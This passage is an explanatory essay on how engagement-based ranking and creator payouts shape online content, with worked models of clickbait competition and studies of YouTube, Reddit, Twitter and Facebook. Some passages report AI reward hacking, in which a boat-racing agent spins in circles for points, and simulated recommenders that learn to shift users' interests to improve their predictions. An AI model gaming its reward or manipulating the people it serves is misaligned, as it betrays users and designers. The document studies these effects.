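An invented example shows how a ranking system could reach such a point. Suppose alarming posts would get 20 replies per 1,000 views if the ranking ignored replies. When the ranking uses predicted replies, each one gives these posts more exposure, and creators respond by sharpening them enough to attract another half a reply per 1,000 views. If the model predicts 20 replies, the posts get 30. The company retrains the model to predict 30, and they get 35. With further retraining, they get 37.5, then 38.75, and the process settles at 40, where prediction and outcome agree. The company's engineers would see the model become steadily more accurate, while alarming posts would draw twice as many replies as they would if the ranking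 ignored replies. The calculation is the same whether or not the posts are true.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable point if the error function is well behaved and the data don't change too much when the model does. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. In the example, it wouldn't settle if each predicted reply led to more than one extra real one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to continuously learning algorithms whose average error catches up with that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

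A model that is stable under retraining may still have more error than a different model would, when each is judged on the data it causes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes settings in which retraining converges on the model with the most error by this measure. Even the model with the least error would only be good at predicting engagement.

The theory does not specify why the data change. It includes strategic classification as a special case, but *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that it assumes people's responses vary smoothly with the model and does not model their aims. Because it leaves out aims, it can describe all three routes, whether creators adapt, grow or copy. The smoothness assumption is harder to justify, because with an attention cliff like the one Chen and colleagues derived, a slight change in ranking could leave some creators with no attention,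 and the supply of content might then change abruptly.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a learning system might come to exploit its effect on the mix of inputs it later receives. They call this effect auto-induced distributional shift. In their example, the inputs are the users of a news recommender. The recommender can make its click predictions more accurate by learning to predict those users better, or by changing their interests and driving away the ones who are hard to predict.

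In simulations, recommenders trained in the ordinary way did little to change users' interests. Recommenders changed those interests earlier, faster and further when training included an outer loop that ran several copies of the system, discarded the worst performers and copied the best. The measure of performance was the same in both cases. A remedy that moved the copies between groups of users worked in simple tests but failed in the simulated news feed.

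The same kind of shift can happen to creators, but a platform's ranking system is less likely to be optimized to cause it. When a company tests two versions of its ranking on different users at the same time, both versions draw on the same pool of posts. If one version encourages creators to mislead people, the resulting posts are available to both versions, so the change doesn't give either one an advantage in the test. The shift in creators is therefore probably a side effect of the ranking, and ordinary tests on users would also tend to miss the damage.

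### Outsiders do the exploiting

AI researchers often illustrate misalignment with a model that exploits its own reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system learned to spin in circles, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. The same system found the loophole, used it and collected the reward.

When a platform pays creators for engagement, people outside the company find the loophole in its ranking system. The ranking model may predict reactions exactly as its engineers trained it to, while creators work out which falsehoods produce those reactions. The model then learns from those posts and users' responses to them. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats failures like this as a separate class, which arises when a model doesn't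 fully account for what other agents will do.

Engineers can watch the boat go round in circles in a simulator before anyone else uses the system, but they can't find a creator's trick that way, because it appears only after real people have had time and a financial reason to discover it. Even a platform without an advanced model would give creators much the same incentive if it counted views and paid for them.

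### An old problem under a new name?

That last point supports those who think the word "alignment" is unnecessary here. To them, a platform that pays for views and gets lies has an ordinary principal-agent problem, like the garage that pays for repairs. Economists have studied such problems for half a century, and they even use the same vocabulary. *Misaligned agents* (2026), a paper on how firms choose managers, describes managers who put too many resources into whatever the firm measures well. It warns that stronger rewards for the badly measured part would only lead to more gaming. The word "alignment" might also suggest that a cleverer model would solve the problem, when a manager could change what the company pays for.

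This is largely right about the creator's side. The worked case above contains no machine learning, and calling its result misalignment doesn't change the algebra. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wouldn't object, since they argue that AI researchers should learn from the economics of contracts. They point out that no contract can cover every situation, because people can't foresee everything or prove everything to a court. They regard badly specified rewards for AI systems as equally routine, even when designers are careful.

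A contract with a person differs from a reward for a machine because law and custom add implied terms to the contract. Suppose someone pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase turns up in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it, knowing that anyone who broke it would be blamed, billed or fired. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over, because its reward has no implied terms.

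Creators are people, so implied terms apply to them. Everyone knows that it is wrong to invent a story about a poisoned water supply. In the worked case, these terms form part of k, and they are weak when an account is anonymous, easy to replace and run from far outside the town. The ranking model, like the robot, has no implied term about truth, so it promotes the invented story if the predicted replies are high enough. A platform therefore combines a model that ignores truth with people who can often deceive with little consequence to themselves.

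The alignment framing also highlights how the pay rule is made. The garage owner wrote the rule that pays mechanics per repair and can read it, but much of a creator's effective pay rule is a learned model that the company keeps retraining on creators' and users' latest behaviour. Nobody at the company decided to reward alarming posts about water. The standard pay models treat the measure as fixed, so performative prediction is useful for describing how the measure and the behaviour change each other.

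Finally, a principal-agent problem exists only when the agent fails the principal, which here is the platform. If false posts bring in advertising revenue and cause the platform no trouble, creators are serving it well, and the harm falls on users and people like the town's water officials. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) defines the "recommender alignment problem" as matching recommendations to the goals of users, designers and society as a whole, and lists clickbait among its earliest recognized cases. Companies that had ranked by expected clicks added measures such as time spent on the page, which they thought harder to game, and later trained models on examples that people had labelled as clickbait.

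Economists can fairly reply that they also have a word for harm to third parties, which is externality. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) treats alignment as one approach among several, alongside fairness, well-being and human rights, and argues that all of these concern people's values. It argues that somebody has to choose which values a ranking system serves, because no method of adding up preferences is neutral. It also notes that creators usually have an incentive to present their work as relevant to as many people as possible, so a platform can't rely on creators to say what their posts are worth.

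## What do creators make once they compete for an engagement ranking?

A creator who earns a fixed amount per unit of engagement can decide how much to deceive without considering other creators. In a feed, that creator may earn nothing if a rival's post scores slightly higher. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this contest between creators who can win through good work, tricks or a mixture of both. The tricks can be any kind of gaming, but the model suits clickbait and provocation better than lies, because its users can tell what a post will be worth to them before they read it.

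### The rules of the game

Each post has some quality, *q*, and some gaming, *g*. The main example is Twitter, whose ranking rewarded retweets without separating plain ones from those where the user adds a comment. A creator can earn plain retweets with better content, which may take hours of fact-checking, or provoke comments by changing a few words to make the post more offensive. Three formulas describe the post:

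user value: u = q − g/t + α

engagement = q + g

creator's cost = q + γg

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for gaming. The baseline *α* is the value to the user of a post that took no effort, compared with doing something else. The parameter *γ*, which lies between 0 and 1, is the effort that gaming takes relative to quality, so gaming is always the easier way to raise engagement.

All the creators choose their posts at the same time, and then a user arrives. The platform excludes any post that would give the user a value below zero, since the user would refuse it. It shows the remaining post with the highest engagement and breaks ties at random. The creator of that post receives a prize of 1, and the others receive nothing, though they have already incurred their costs.

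### Two creators and one kind of user

Suppose two creators compete, with t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.1. A creator willing to spend the whole prize could put it all into quality, and the post would then have an engagement of 1 and give the user a value of 2.

Gaming buys ten times as much engagement for the same money, so a creator who wants to win starts there. The first unit of gaming costs 0.1 and uses up the user's baseline value of 1. Any more would drive the user away unless the creator added an equal amount of quality to make up for it. From this point, one unit of each costs 1.1 and adds 2 to engagement. The remaining 0.9 buys 0.9/1.1 = 0.82 of these pairs, so the finished post has 1.82 of gaming and 0.82 of quality:

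engagement = 1.82 + 0.82 = 2.64

user value = 0.82 − 1.82 + 1 = 0

This post beats the honest one easily, even though the user would much rather have the honest one.

Creators won't always spend that much. If both spent 0.5, either could spend 0.51 and win every time. If both spent 1, each would win half the time and lose 0.5 on average, so it would be better to stay out. So no fixed amount is an equilibrium when both creators behave alike. In equilibrium, each picks an amount at random, with everything between 0 and 1 equally likely. Spending *s* against such a rival wins with probability *s*, so the expected profit is *s* − *s* = 0 for any amount, and neither creator can gain by changing. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium in which both creators follow the same strategy.

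To find what the user gets, start with a post that costs s. If s is below 0.1, the creator buys only gaming, 10s of it, and the user gets 1 − 10s. If s is 0.1 or more, the user gets zero. The platform shows the more expensive post, because it has more engagement. Both creators spend less than s with probability s², so the winning amount has a density of 2s, and:

expected user value = ∫ (1 − 10s) · 2s ds, from s = 0 to s = 0.1

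= 0.01 − 0.0067 ≈ 0.003

More creators would help only slightly. The same calculation for larger numbers gives a figure that rises toward 0.05 but never reaches it.

If the platform instead picked at random from the posts that the user would accept, effort wouldn't improve a creator's chances, so creators would put in none. The user would then get the baseline value of 1, about 300 times what they get under engagement ranking.

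Immorlica and colleagues prove that with identical users, random recommendation leaves users better off than engagement ranking whenever α is positive, meaning that effortless posts are worth something to them. If α is zero or negative, both leave the user with nothing. A positive α is plausible for a friend's holiday photographs but much less so for investigative journalism. A platform would also have little reason to recommend at random, because effortless posts attract no engagement in this example.

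### Why gaming and quality rise together

Creators in this model make their posts better to keep users from leaving. A post with more gaming needs higher quality to remain acceptable, so the posts with the most gaming are also the best made. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for identical users when gaming takes effort. When users differ in how much gaming they tolerate, the pattern holds among posts aimed at the same kind of user but may not hold across all posts.

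This matches a familiar type of video, the well-researched documentary with a ridiculous title. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Clickbait or Fake News and Real News* (2020) gets a similar result from a different model, in which news organizations serve some consumers who are gullible and others who read only real news. An organization with a bigger budget produces more real news and also more clickbait or fake news.

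The same logic leads to a stranger result, which is that making gaming more expensive can lower the quality of what users see. When gaming is free, a creator can spend the whole budget on the quality needed to make up for it. When gaming costs half as much as quality, the first unit alone takes 0.5, and each further unit of quality comes with another 0.5 of spending on gaming. With t and α still at 1, the average quality of the winning post is:

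(2/3 − γ + γ³/3) / (1 + γ)

The user's average value is γ²/3. The table gives averages for the post the user sees, with two alternative ranking rules for comparison.

| Ranking rule | Cost of gaming (γ) | Gaming | Quality | User value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.1 | 1.51 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.14 | 0.083 |
| Quality | any | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
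| Random | any | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Immorlica and colleagues conclude from the quality column that platforms could improve what users see by publishing how they score posts. Gaming would then take less effort, because creators would no longer waste effort working out the scoring rule. The researchers suggest that Twitter's release of its algorithm may have had this effect.

In the last column, user value rises as gaming takes more effort, even though quality falls, because the amount of gaming falls faster. Of the first three rows, the one where gaming takes no effort has the best-made posts, but users get no benefit from them. A platform that cared about user value would want gaming to take a lot of effort, and in this example it would do even better to stop ranking by engagement. No platform can rank perfectly by quality, but Immorlica and colleagues think even a noisy quality ranking, based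 on occasional user feedback, might be worthwhile.

### When users differ

Engagement ranking can fail even at producing engagement. Consider a case with two creators where gaming takes no effort, α is 1, and half the users tolerate almost no gaming while the other half have a tolerance of 0.5. A post with enough tricks to win over the tolerant half repels everyone else, so each creator has to pick a group, and in equilibrium they pick either one with equal probability. A quarter of the time, both creators target the tolerant users, and the other users find nothing acceptable. Creators also invest less when competing for only half the audience.

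The equilibrium formulas give an average engagement of about 0.41 in this case. If the platform ranked by quality, every post would suit everyone, the creators would compete for the whole audience, and engagement would average 0.67. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement when there are many groups with well-separated tolerances, and their numerical estimates suggest that two groups are enough.

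This result should interest a company that cares only about advertising revenue, but it depends on users being different. When users are all alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking. In the worked case with γ = 0.1, engagement is about 2.03, three times as much as under quality ranking. Differences among users also weaken the comparison with random recommendation. In a version of the model based on watch time, with two kinds of user, engagement ranking serves users sometimes better and sometimes worse than random recommendation.

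### A test on Twitter data

Immorlica and colleagues looked for a link between gaming and quality in the Twitter survey by Milli and colleagues. They describe the survey as having 1,730 participants, but it had 806, who took part 1,730 times in total. They used readers' ratings of the author's anger, from 0 to 4, as a proxy for gaming, and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. They then calculated rank correlations, which measure how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1.

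| Tweets | Engagement feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

Angrier tweets had more likes in every case, and only the last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pattern also appears in the chronological feed, so the ranking system's choice of tweets can't be the whole explanation. That feed may still reflect the ranking system's influence on creators. As Milli and colleagues point out, if users have learned to write what the algorithm rewards, their tweets will appear in both feeds.

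The correlations are weak, however, and the measures of quality and gaming are even weaker. Likes, the measure of quality, are a form of engagement, which gaming is assumed to raise, so angry tweets could collect more likes even if the people who wrote them put no effort into quality. Likes also depend on how many followers a person has. Anger is no better as a measure of gaming, since a person may be sincerely and justifiably angry.

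Two results add to the doubt. Many other emotions in the survey, including positive ones, also went with more likes, so users may simply like emotional tweets. And in the engagement feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political or other tweets separately, so part of it must come from differences between the two groups, for example if political tweets were both angrier and more popular. The data are consistent with the theory, but they would look much the same if it were wrong. They also don't measure whether a tweet was true.

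### Competition without tricks

Most models of creators competing for recommendations leave out gaming, but they still show how competition affects content when nobody cheats.

In the exposure games of Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, creators want only to be seen. The ranking system represents each user's tastes and each post as a list of numbers and computes a score for how well they match. A setting called the temperature, *τ*, determines how closely exposure follows the scores:

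share of exposure for post i = exp(scoreᵢ/τ) / sum of exp(score/τ) over all posts

If two posts score 0.8 and 0.6 for a user, the better match gets 88% of the exposure at a temperature of τ = 0.1 but only 55% at τ = 1. Platforms may raise the temperature to explore what else a user might like, but Hron and colleagues found that this makes content less varied. When exposure is nearly random, niche creators can't reliably reach the people who want their content, so everyone makes content for the average user. At low temperatures, creators specialize and defend their niches, and sometimes there is no stable outcome. In simulations based on film ratings and music listening, creators were already making much the same content at τ = 1.

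Hron and colleagues suggest running such simulations before a company changes its algorithm, because ordinary user tests tend to miss how creators will respond.

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models creators who choose a genre as well as a level of quality, with higher quality costing more to produce. Whether they specialize depends on how steeply costs rise for content that is good in several ways at once. When all creators work in one genre, competition eliminates their profits, but specialists can make a profit because they face less direct competition. Profits in the gaming model follow a similar pattern. Creators expect no profit in the first worked case, where users are identical, but each expects a profit of 0.25 when there are two groups of users.

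*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) models creators who care about how much users engage as well as how many see the post. Each creator has a fixed amount of effort to divide among features, which are roughly like topics, and in equilibrium puts all of it into one. In a simple case where each user cares about only one topic, creators split across topics in the same proportions as users, so if 60% of users want cooking, about 60% of creators will make cooking videos. On film-rating data, users did best when the platform always showed them the closest match.

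That result seems to favor engagement ranking because Acharya and colleagues define a user's benefit as the amount of engagement, which means more engagement can't be bad for users. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026), which compares rules for choosing a winner among competing creators, also measures user welfare by engagement. Such models can show whether a feed will be varied or monotonous, but not whether it will be misleading, because creators in them can't gain engagement by making users worse off.

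### When users find out only afterwards

Users in the gaming model are never worse off for reading a post, because they know its value in advance and skip any post with negative value. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that real users can't always judge a post without reading it. Someone who believes the false water story also can't foresee the harm it will do them.

The model needs only a small change to allow for this. Keep t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.1, but suppose that users foresee only half the harm that gaming will do them. The platform makes the same mistake, because it judges what users will accept from their past clicks. A creator who spends the whole prize can now buy two units of gaming, for 0.2, before users start to refuse. After that, each further unit of gaming needs only half a unit of quality to go with it, at a total cost of 0.6. The remaining 0.8 therefore buys another 1.33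 of gaming and 0.67 of quality. The user expects to break even but gets:

0.67 − 3.33 + 1 = −1.67

If users foresee none of the harm, quality no longer helps to keep them, and creators buy only gaming. In every case, creators still choose their spending evenly between 0 and 1, for the same reason as before. The averages for the post that the user sees are:

| Harm that users foresee | Gaming | Quality | User value |
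|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.51 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Half | 2.76 | 0.39 | −1.36 |
| None | 6.67 | 0 | −5.67 |

The units are arbitrary, but the sign shows whether users end up better or worse off than if they had stayed away. If users foresee all of the harm, competition at worst leaves them no better off, but if they foresee half of it or none, the average post leaves them worse off.

The case for making gaming easy also fails when users foresee nothing. In that case, making gaming harder by raising γ from 0.1 to 0.5 improves user value from −5.67 to −0.33 without reducing quality, which was already zero. Publishing a scoring rule may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as letting outsiders check it. But if publication makes lies easier to optimize, this model gives no reason to expect users to benefit.

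Users might protect themselves by checking stories, but that takes effort. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024) models users who want to share only true stories but have to look closely to tell which ones are true. Checking isn't worth the effort when false stories are rare, but it becomes worthwhile when they are common and superficially plausible. Users' caution therefore gives little protection against an occasional false story in a mostly true feed.

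A creator can exploit this by being honest most of the time. Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, modelled a news outlet that wants to spread false stories to readers who prefer true ones. The outlet's most successful strategies mix the two, with more false stories when engagement is high and more true ones to win readers back when they drift away. Readers who pay only moderate attention end up engaging more with the false stories, despite their preference. Quality and deception again go together, but in different posts, and the false posts use up trust that the accurate ones earn.

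In data Stewart and colleagues collected, both members of the public and Twitter users who had shared links to misinformation sites said they strongly preferred to click on and share accurate news. The researchers then compared 20,000 accuracy ratings of 1,000 headlines with the headlines' engagement on Facebook. Headlines from mainstream sites got more engagement when they seemed more accurate, while those from misinformation sites got less.

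This fits the model, though the two kinds of site may also have different readers. The ratings measure how accurate a headline seemed, not whether it was true. The outlet in the main version of the model wants to spread falsehoods for their own sake, whereas a creator in a payout programme may not care either way.

Readers do seem to react after enough disappointments. The Media Management and Transformation Centre (2021), a Swedish research group, described a study of more than 2 million tweets and Facebook posts by media outlets, in which an algorithm identified clickbait from the wording. On Facebook, outlets gained interactions by using more clickbait until it made up about 21% of their posts. Beyond that, they got less interaction than they could have had, which the researchers attributed to annoyed readers. That limit still allows about one clickbait post in five, and clickbait is easier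 to recognize afterwards than a false claim about the water supply.

The limit also works only if readers remember who disappointed them. Readers of an anonymous page may never notice its name, and they are more likely to think a little less of the whole feed. If a thousand such pages share a feed equally, each bears about a thousandth of the damage it does to people's willingness to open the app.

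## Do real creators change their work when the reward changes?

Models of competition rest on the assumption that creators notice what earns a reward and make more of it. This is hard to test on a real platform, because a creator who earns more may be more talented or ambitious and would have posted more anyway. The best evidence comes from cases where a platform changed the reward for some creators but not for similar ones. Creators do respond, sometimes strongly, but researchers have mostly tracked posts, likes and topics, and have rarely checked whether the posts were true.

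### Extra advertisements on YouTube

YouTube used to allow one advertising break in videos shorter than ten minutes and any number in longer ones. Few creators knew this rule until late 2015, when YouTube released a new tool for placing breaks that made it obvious. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2024) uses this change to study over 15,000 German YouTubers and more than a million videos.

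Creators choose how long their videos run, so those who stretched them past ten minutes may have been the most commercially minded. Kerkhof therefore used the typical length of each creator's videos before the tool came out to predict who would gain extra ad breaks. Someone who made nine-minute videos could reach the threshold more easily than someone who made four-minute videos, and neither had picked that length with the rule in mind. Kerkhof then compared how video subjects changed among creators predicted to gain breaks with how they changed among other creators over the same period, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

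Creators who could show more advertisements became about 20 percentage points less likely to copy the subjects that drew the most views, a drop of about half from the starting rate. The effect came from creators with at least 1,000 subscribers, who had enough viewers for the extra income to be worth some effort.

Critics of advertising usually expect the opposite, that creators will crowd into popular subjects. Kerkhof argues that viewers dislike advertising breaks and can easily switch when there are many similar videos, so a creator with an unusual subject is less likely to lose them. In a 2019 draft, Kerkhof also found that videos with more breaks got more views but relatively fewer likes. Quality may have slipped, or the advertisements themselves may have annoyed viewers.

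An earlier study, by Sun and Zhu (2013), found that bloggers on a Chinese platform moved *towards* popular topics after they began receiving a share of advertising revenue. *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) reports that the quality of their posts also rose. The advertisements on those blogs were unobtrusive, so readers had little reason to go elsewhere. In both cases creators changed their work to earn more, but they changed it in different directions because their audiences reacted differently.

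### Losing the right to earn

In February 2018 YouTube stopped paying channels that had fewer than 1,000 subscribers or less than 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. A channel with 980 subscribers is probably much like one with 1,020, so the rule is the likely cause of any sharp difference between channels just below and just above the line. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study 484 German creators with between 900 and 1,200 subscribers. Creators just above and just below the line hadn't differed significantly before the change.

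Over the next six months, creators who lost their place in the programme uploaded 2.8 fewer videos a month than those who kept it. The whole sample averaged 3.2 videos a month, but that mostly reflects the excluded creators, who made up four in five of the sample. If the gap was the same throughout the sample, excluded creators uploaded about 2.7 videos a month and the others about 5.5, so exclusion roughly halved output. Only about a hundred creators kept their place, so the comparison group is small.

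Viewers also seemed to like the excluded creators' videos less. Likes as a share of all likes and dislikes were 4.8 percentage points lower, against an average of 91%, though this result is only weakly significant. The researchers also report a loss of variety, based on excluded creators using 25 fewer different keywords a month to describe their videos, against an average of 42. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who uploads half as many videos will use fewer keywords even if the videos are just as varied.

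Income alone is unlikely to explain such a large response, because YouTube said that 99% of the creators it removed had been earning less than $100 a year. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues think many of them were upset at losing their status as YouTube partners, and the drop in uploads came almost entirely from people who had been on the site longest. The study therefore measures the effect of belonging to a payout programme, including the recognition that comes with it, rather than the effect of the money alone.

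YouTube had already restricted payments in 2017, after advertisers boycotted the site over ads appearing next to hate speech. Rasskazova (2026), in *Content demonetisation and creators' participation*, compared affected creators with others before and after the new rules and found that the affected ones cut their weekly uploads by 10%. The fall ranged from 1% to 12%, depending on audience size. Between March and October, 3.3% of the creators in the sample stopped posting. The upload figures count videos regardless of content, so the drop could mean that creators were making fewer objectionable videos or that harmless creators had become discouraged.

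Some creators turned to other sources of income. Andres, Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues (2026), in *Staying for Discovery, Monetizing Elsewhere*, followed about 8,400 video creators on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly. After YouTube tightened its rules, creators with a linked YouTube channel made more members-only material than those without one, and their number of paying supporters and membership income grew faster, by about 9%. The increase in paid material was largest among creators whose videos had been most at risk of demonetization. They didn't cut back on free posts, and they still depended on YouTube to find an audience.

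This limits what demonetization can achieve. A creator who loses advertising income but keeps the exposure can still earn money from it, so the incentive to attract attention remains.

### Attention as a reward

When a platform assigns exposure at random, researchers get a much cleaner test than most rule changes provide. Hu, Huang and Zhang report such an experiment on a large Asian short-video platform in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*. For two weeks in 2022, the platform gave extra weight in its ranking to videos by 480,048 randomly chosen creators, all with fewer than 1,000 followers.

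In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) used records of two billion posts on the forum site Reddit to compare people whose posts went viral with people whose posts didn't. Srinivasan repeated the comparison with nine thousand TikTok creators. In a separate experiment on Reddit, Srinivasan had a thousand automated accounts add AI-written comments to posts by randomly chosen users, then tracked what 90,000 users posted over the following week.

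| Study | Extra attention | Increase in posting |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, experiment | 266% more exposure | 5.9% |
| Srinivasan, Reddit experiment | Three added comments | 15% |
| Srinivasan, Reddit records | A post in the top fifth for attention | 183% |
| Srinivasan, TikTok records | A viral video | 190% |

The last two rows don't come from random assignment, so something else could have made people both more popular and more prolific, such as learning to make better videos. But posting jumped right after the hit and then faded, which doesn't look like a gradual gain in skill. Reddit doesn't pay its users, and most of them are anonymous, so attention seems to motivate people even when they can't easily turn it into money or fame.

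The effect of attention on posting shrinks as attention grows. On Reddit, the first 20 upvotes had a large effect and the next 200 added little. Adding six comments in the experiment had no effect, partly because other users were more likely to downvote those comments and accuse the accounts of being bots.

People also differ widely in how strongly they respond to engagement. In *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) analysed an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users that gave some of them extra prominence for two weeks. For each additional like, reply or retweet, the average user spent 8.4 more seconds on the site over the following two weeks, while the most responsive 1% spent over two minutes more. People who responded strongly also posted more. These strong responders tended to have older accounts and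 more followers, so they don't much resemble someone running a batch of disposable pages.

These experiments measure what happens when some creators gain exposure at others' expense. As Mummalaneni and colleagues point out, if Twitter had boosted everyone equally, the order of posts wouldn't have changed. But a payout programme can raise the reward for every creator at once, so its effect could be quite different.

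Ranking can change how much people post even when their own reward stays the same. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues hid videos by some very popular creators from randomly chosen users of a video platform that doesn't pay for uploads. Those users watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more, even though their own videos became no more popular. The researchers think that seeing many videos by very popular creators makes people feel they can't compete.

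Platforms probably know much more about this than they publish. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024), partly written by Meta employees, mentions that groups of Instagram creators posted more when the company sent them more traffic. A non-disclosure agreement kept the details out of the paper.

Hu and colleagues report that creators who got extra exposure posted more without any loss of quality. According to CUHK Business School, the researchers measured quality by the rates at which viewers liked, commented on and forwarded the videos. These are all forms of engagement, so if creators had switched to misleading titles that drew more comments, the measured quality of their videos would have gone up.

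### Likes, outrage and false headlines

In 2021 Brady and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and found that people expressed more outrage after their earlier outrage had earned likes and shares. In *From Likes to Trusts*, a review of research on social rewards, Ceylan and Wood (2026) note that the increase was especially large on days when users had received more positive reactions than usual. Users with a long history of outrage kept expressing it even when they got no positive reactions.

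News events make this hard to interpret, because a scandal can produce several days of angry tweets and several days of likes for them even if the likes don't influence what anyone writes. Brady and colleagues also ran two small experiments, with 240 people in all, which supported the idea that the feedback itself influences what people write, but their research measured outrage rather than deception.

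Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) asked a total of 2,476 participants across their experiments which true and false headlines they would share. The 15% with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false news shared, and habit mattered more than political leaning or a dislike of careful reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded some participants for sharing misinformation, then stopped the rewards. These participants kept sharing more misinformation than people who had never been rewarded for it, even though they said they wanted to share accurate news.

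Ceylan and Wood have since run experiments, not yet published, that come closest to testing how engagement rewards affect the accuracy of what people share. In a simulation of Facebook, they rewarded some participants for sharing interesting posts and others for sharing accurate ones. People rewarded for interest shared more of the interesting posts, whether true or false. People rewarded for accuracy shared true posts even when they were dull.

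So rewarding people for what is interesting can lead them to spread more falsehoods, even if they don't want to mislead anyone. It is less clear how far this applies to a creator who runs a page. The participants chose from posts the researchers supplied, so they didn't have to invent a story, and they had no followers or payments to lose if they were caught. In the earlier model of a creator choosing between quality and deception, *k* measures these costs, and in the simulation they were close to zero. The experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to someone passing on rumours from an anonymous account, but a poor guide to a newspaper.

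### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its main feed would favour what it called meaningful social interactions, particularly conversations between friends and family. In September 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* reported how the scoring worked, based on leaked company documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment or reshare 30. Facebook adjusted the points for how closely connected the people were.

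Publishers soon told Facebook that this was rewarding the wrong things. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to an official there that divisive posts were now doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He cited a list of things that white people supposedly say, which had drawn thousands of comments while BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals did poorly.

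Political parties in Europe had similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that it had increased the share of its posts that were negative from about half to 80% because of the new ranking.

Facebook's spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divisions had been growing since long before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, an engineering executive, said people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team working to limit this.

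The complaints are testimony from people who had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed depended on the site for traffic, and a party that attacks its opponents may prefer to blame an algorithm. The Polish party's team estimated its own figures. Nobody compared the party with a similar one that the new ranking didn't affect, and politics may have been getting nastier anyway.

The accounts from Peretti and the Polish team are still useful, because the traffic experiments show that creators reacted but not what they were thinking. Both said they had noticed what the ranking rewarded and changed their work to match, which is the process that the models of gaming assume. Peretti was also complaining about an incentive he would have preferred not to face.

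They described divisiveness and negativity, though, rather than falsehood. In the leaked documents, Facebook's researchers did observe that misinformation was unusually common among reshared posts, but this was about what users passed along and doesn't show that creators made more false posts after 2018.

### Does pay make creators more deceptive?

None of the YouTube studies checked whether the videos were true, so they provide no direct evidence about deception. Being paid often looks beneficial on the things they did measure. Paid creators uploaded more and, in the partner-programme study, got a slightly higher share of likes. Extra advertising made YouTubers' subjects more varied, and revenue sharing improved the Chinese blogs. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues also cite research on a creative-writing site, where authors who earned advertising revenue responded to competition with more effort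 and originality than those who didn't. But Hu and colleagues cite work suggesting that financial incentives don't consistently improve video quality.

These benefits don't rule out an increase in deception, because in the simple model of a paid creator, higher pay raises both quality and deception. Likes aren't much help in telling the two apart, since viewers who believe a false story may like it.

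Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Asymmetric Returns to Misinformation*, studied how creators responded to a change in attention rather than pay. They followed 16,208 creators on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, while a misleading story known as the "kill line" spread there in late 2025. They used language models to identify misinformation, and estimated that the surge of attention raised creators' production of misinformation by 7.6%.

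On average, creators' follower growth didn't change significantly. But weekly follower growth rose by 81% for smaller creators and fell by 33% for established ones. This fits the idea that deception suits people with little reputation to lose. It doesn't show that creators posted misinformation to gain followers, since a widely discussed misleading story will lead to more misleading posts even if nobody is thinking about their audience.

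Science Feedback's *Online misinformation pays. Why?* found that 55.6% of eligible low-credibility YouTube channels earned advertising money, compared with 75.0% of high-credibility ones. These figures don't show whether payment changed what creators made, because a channel may have been unreliable long before it was paid. Researchers could learn more by comparing the accuracy of the same creators' posts before and after a sudden change in a payment rule, which X has made several times.

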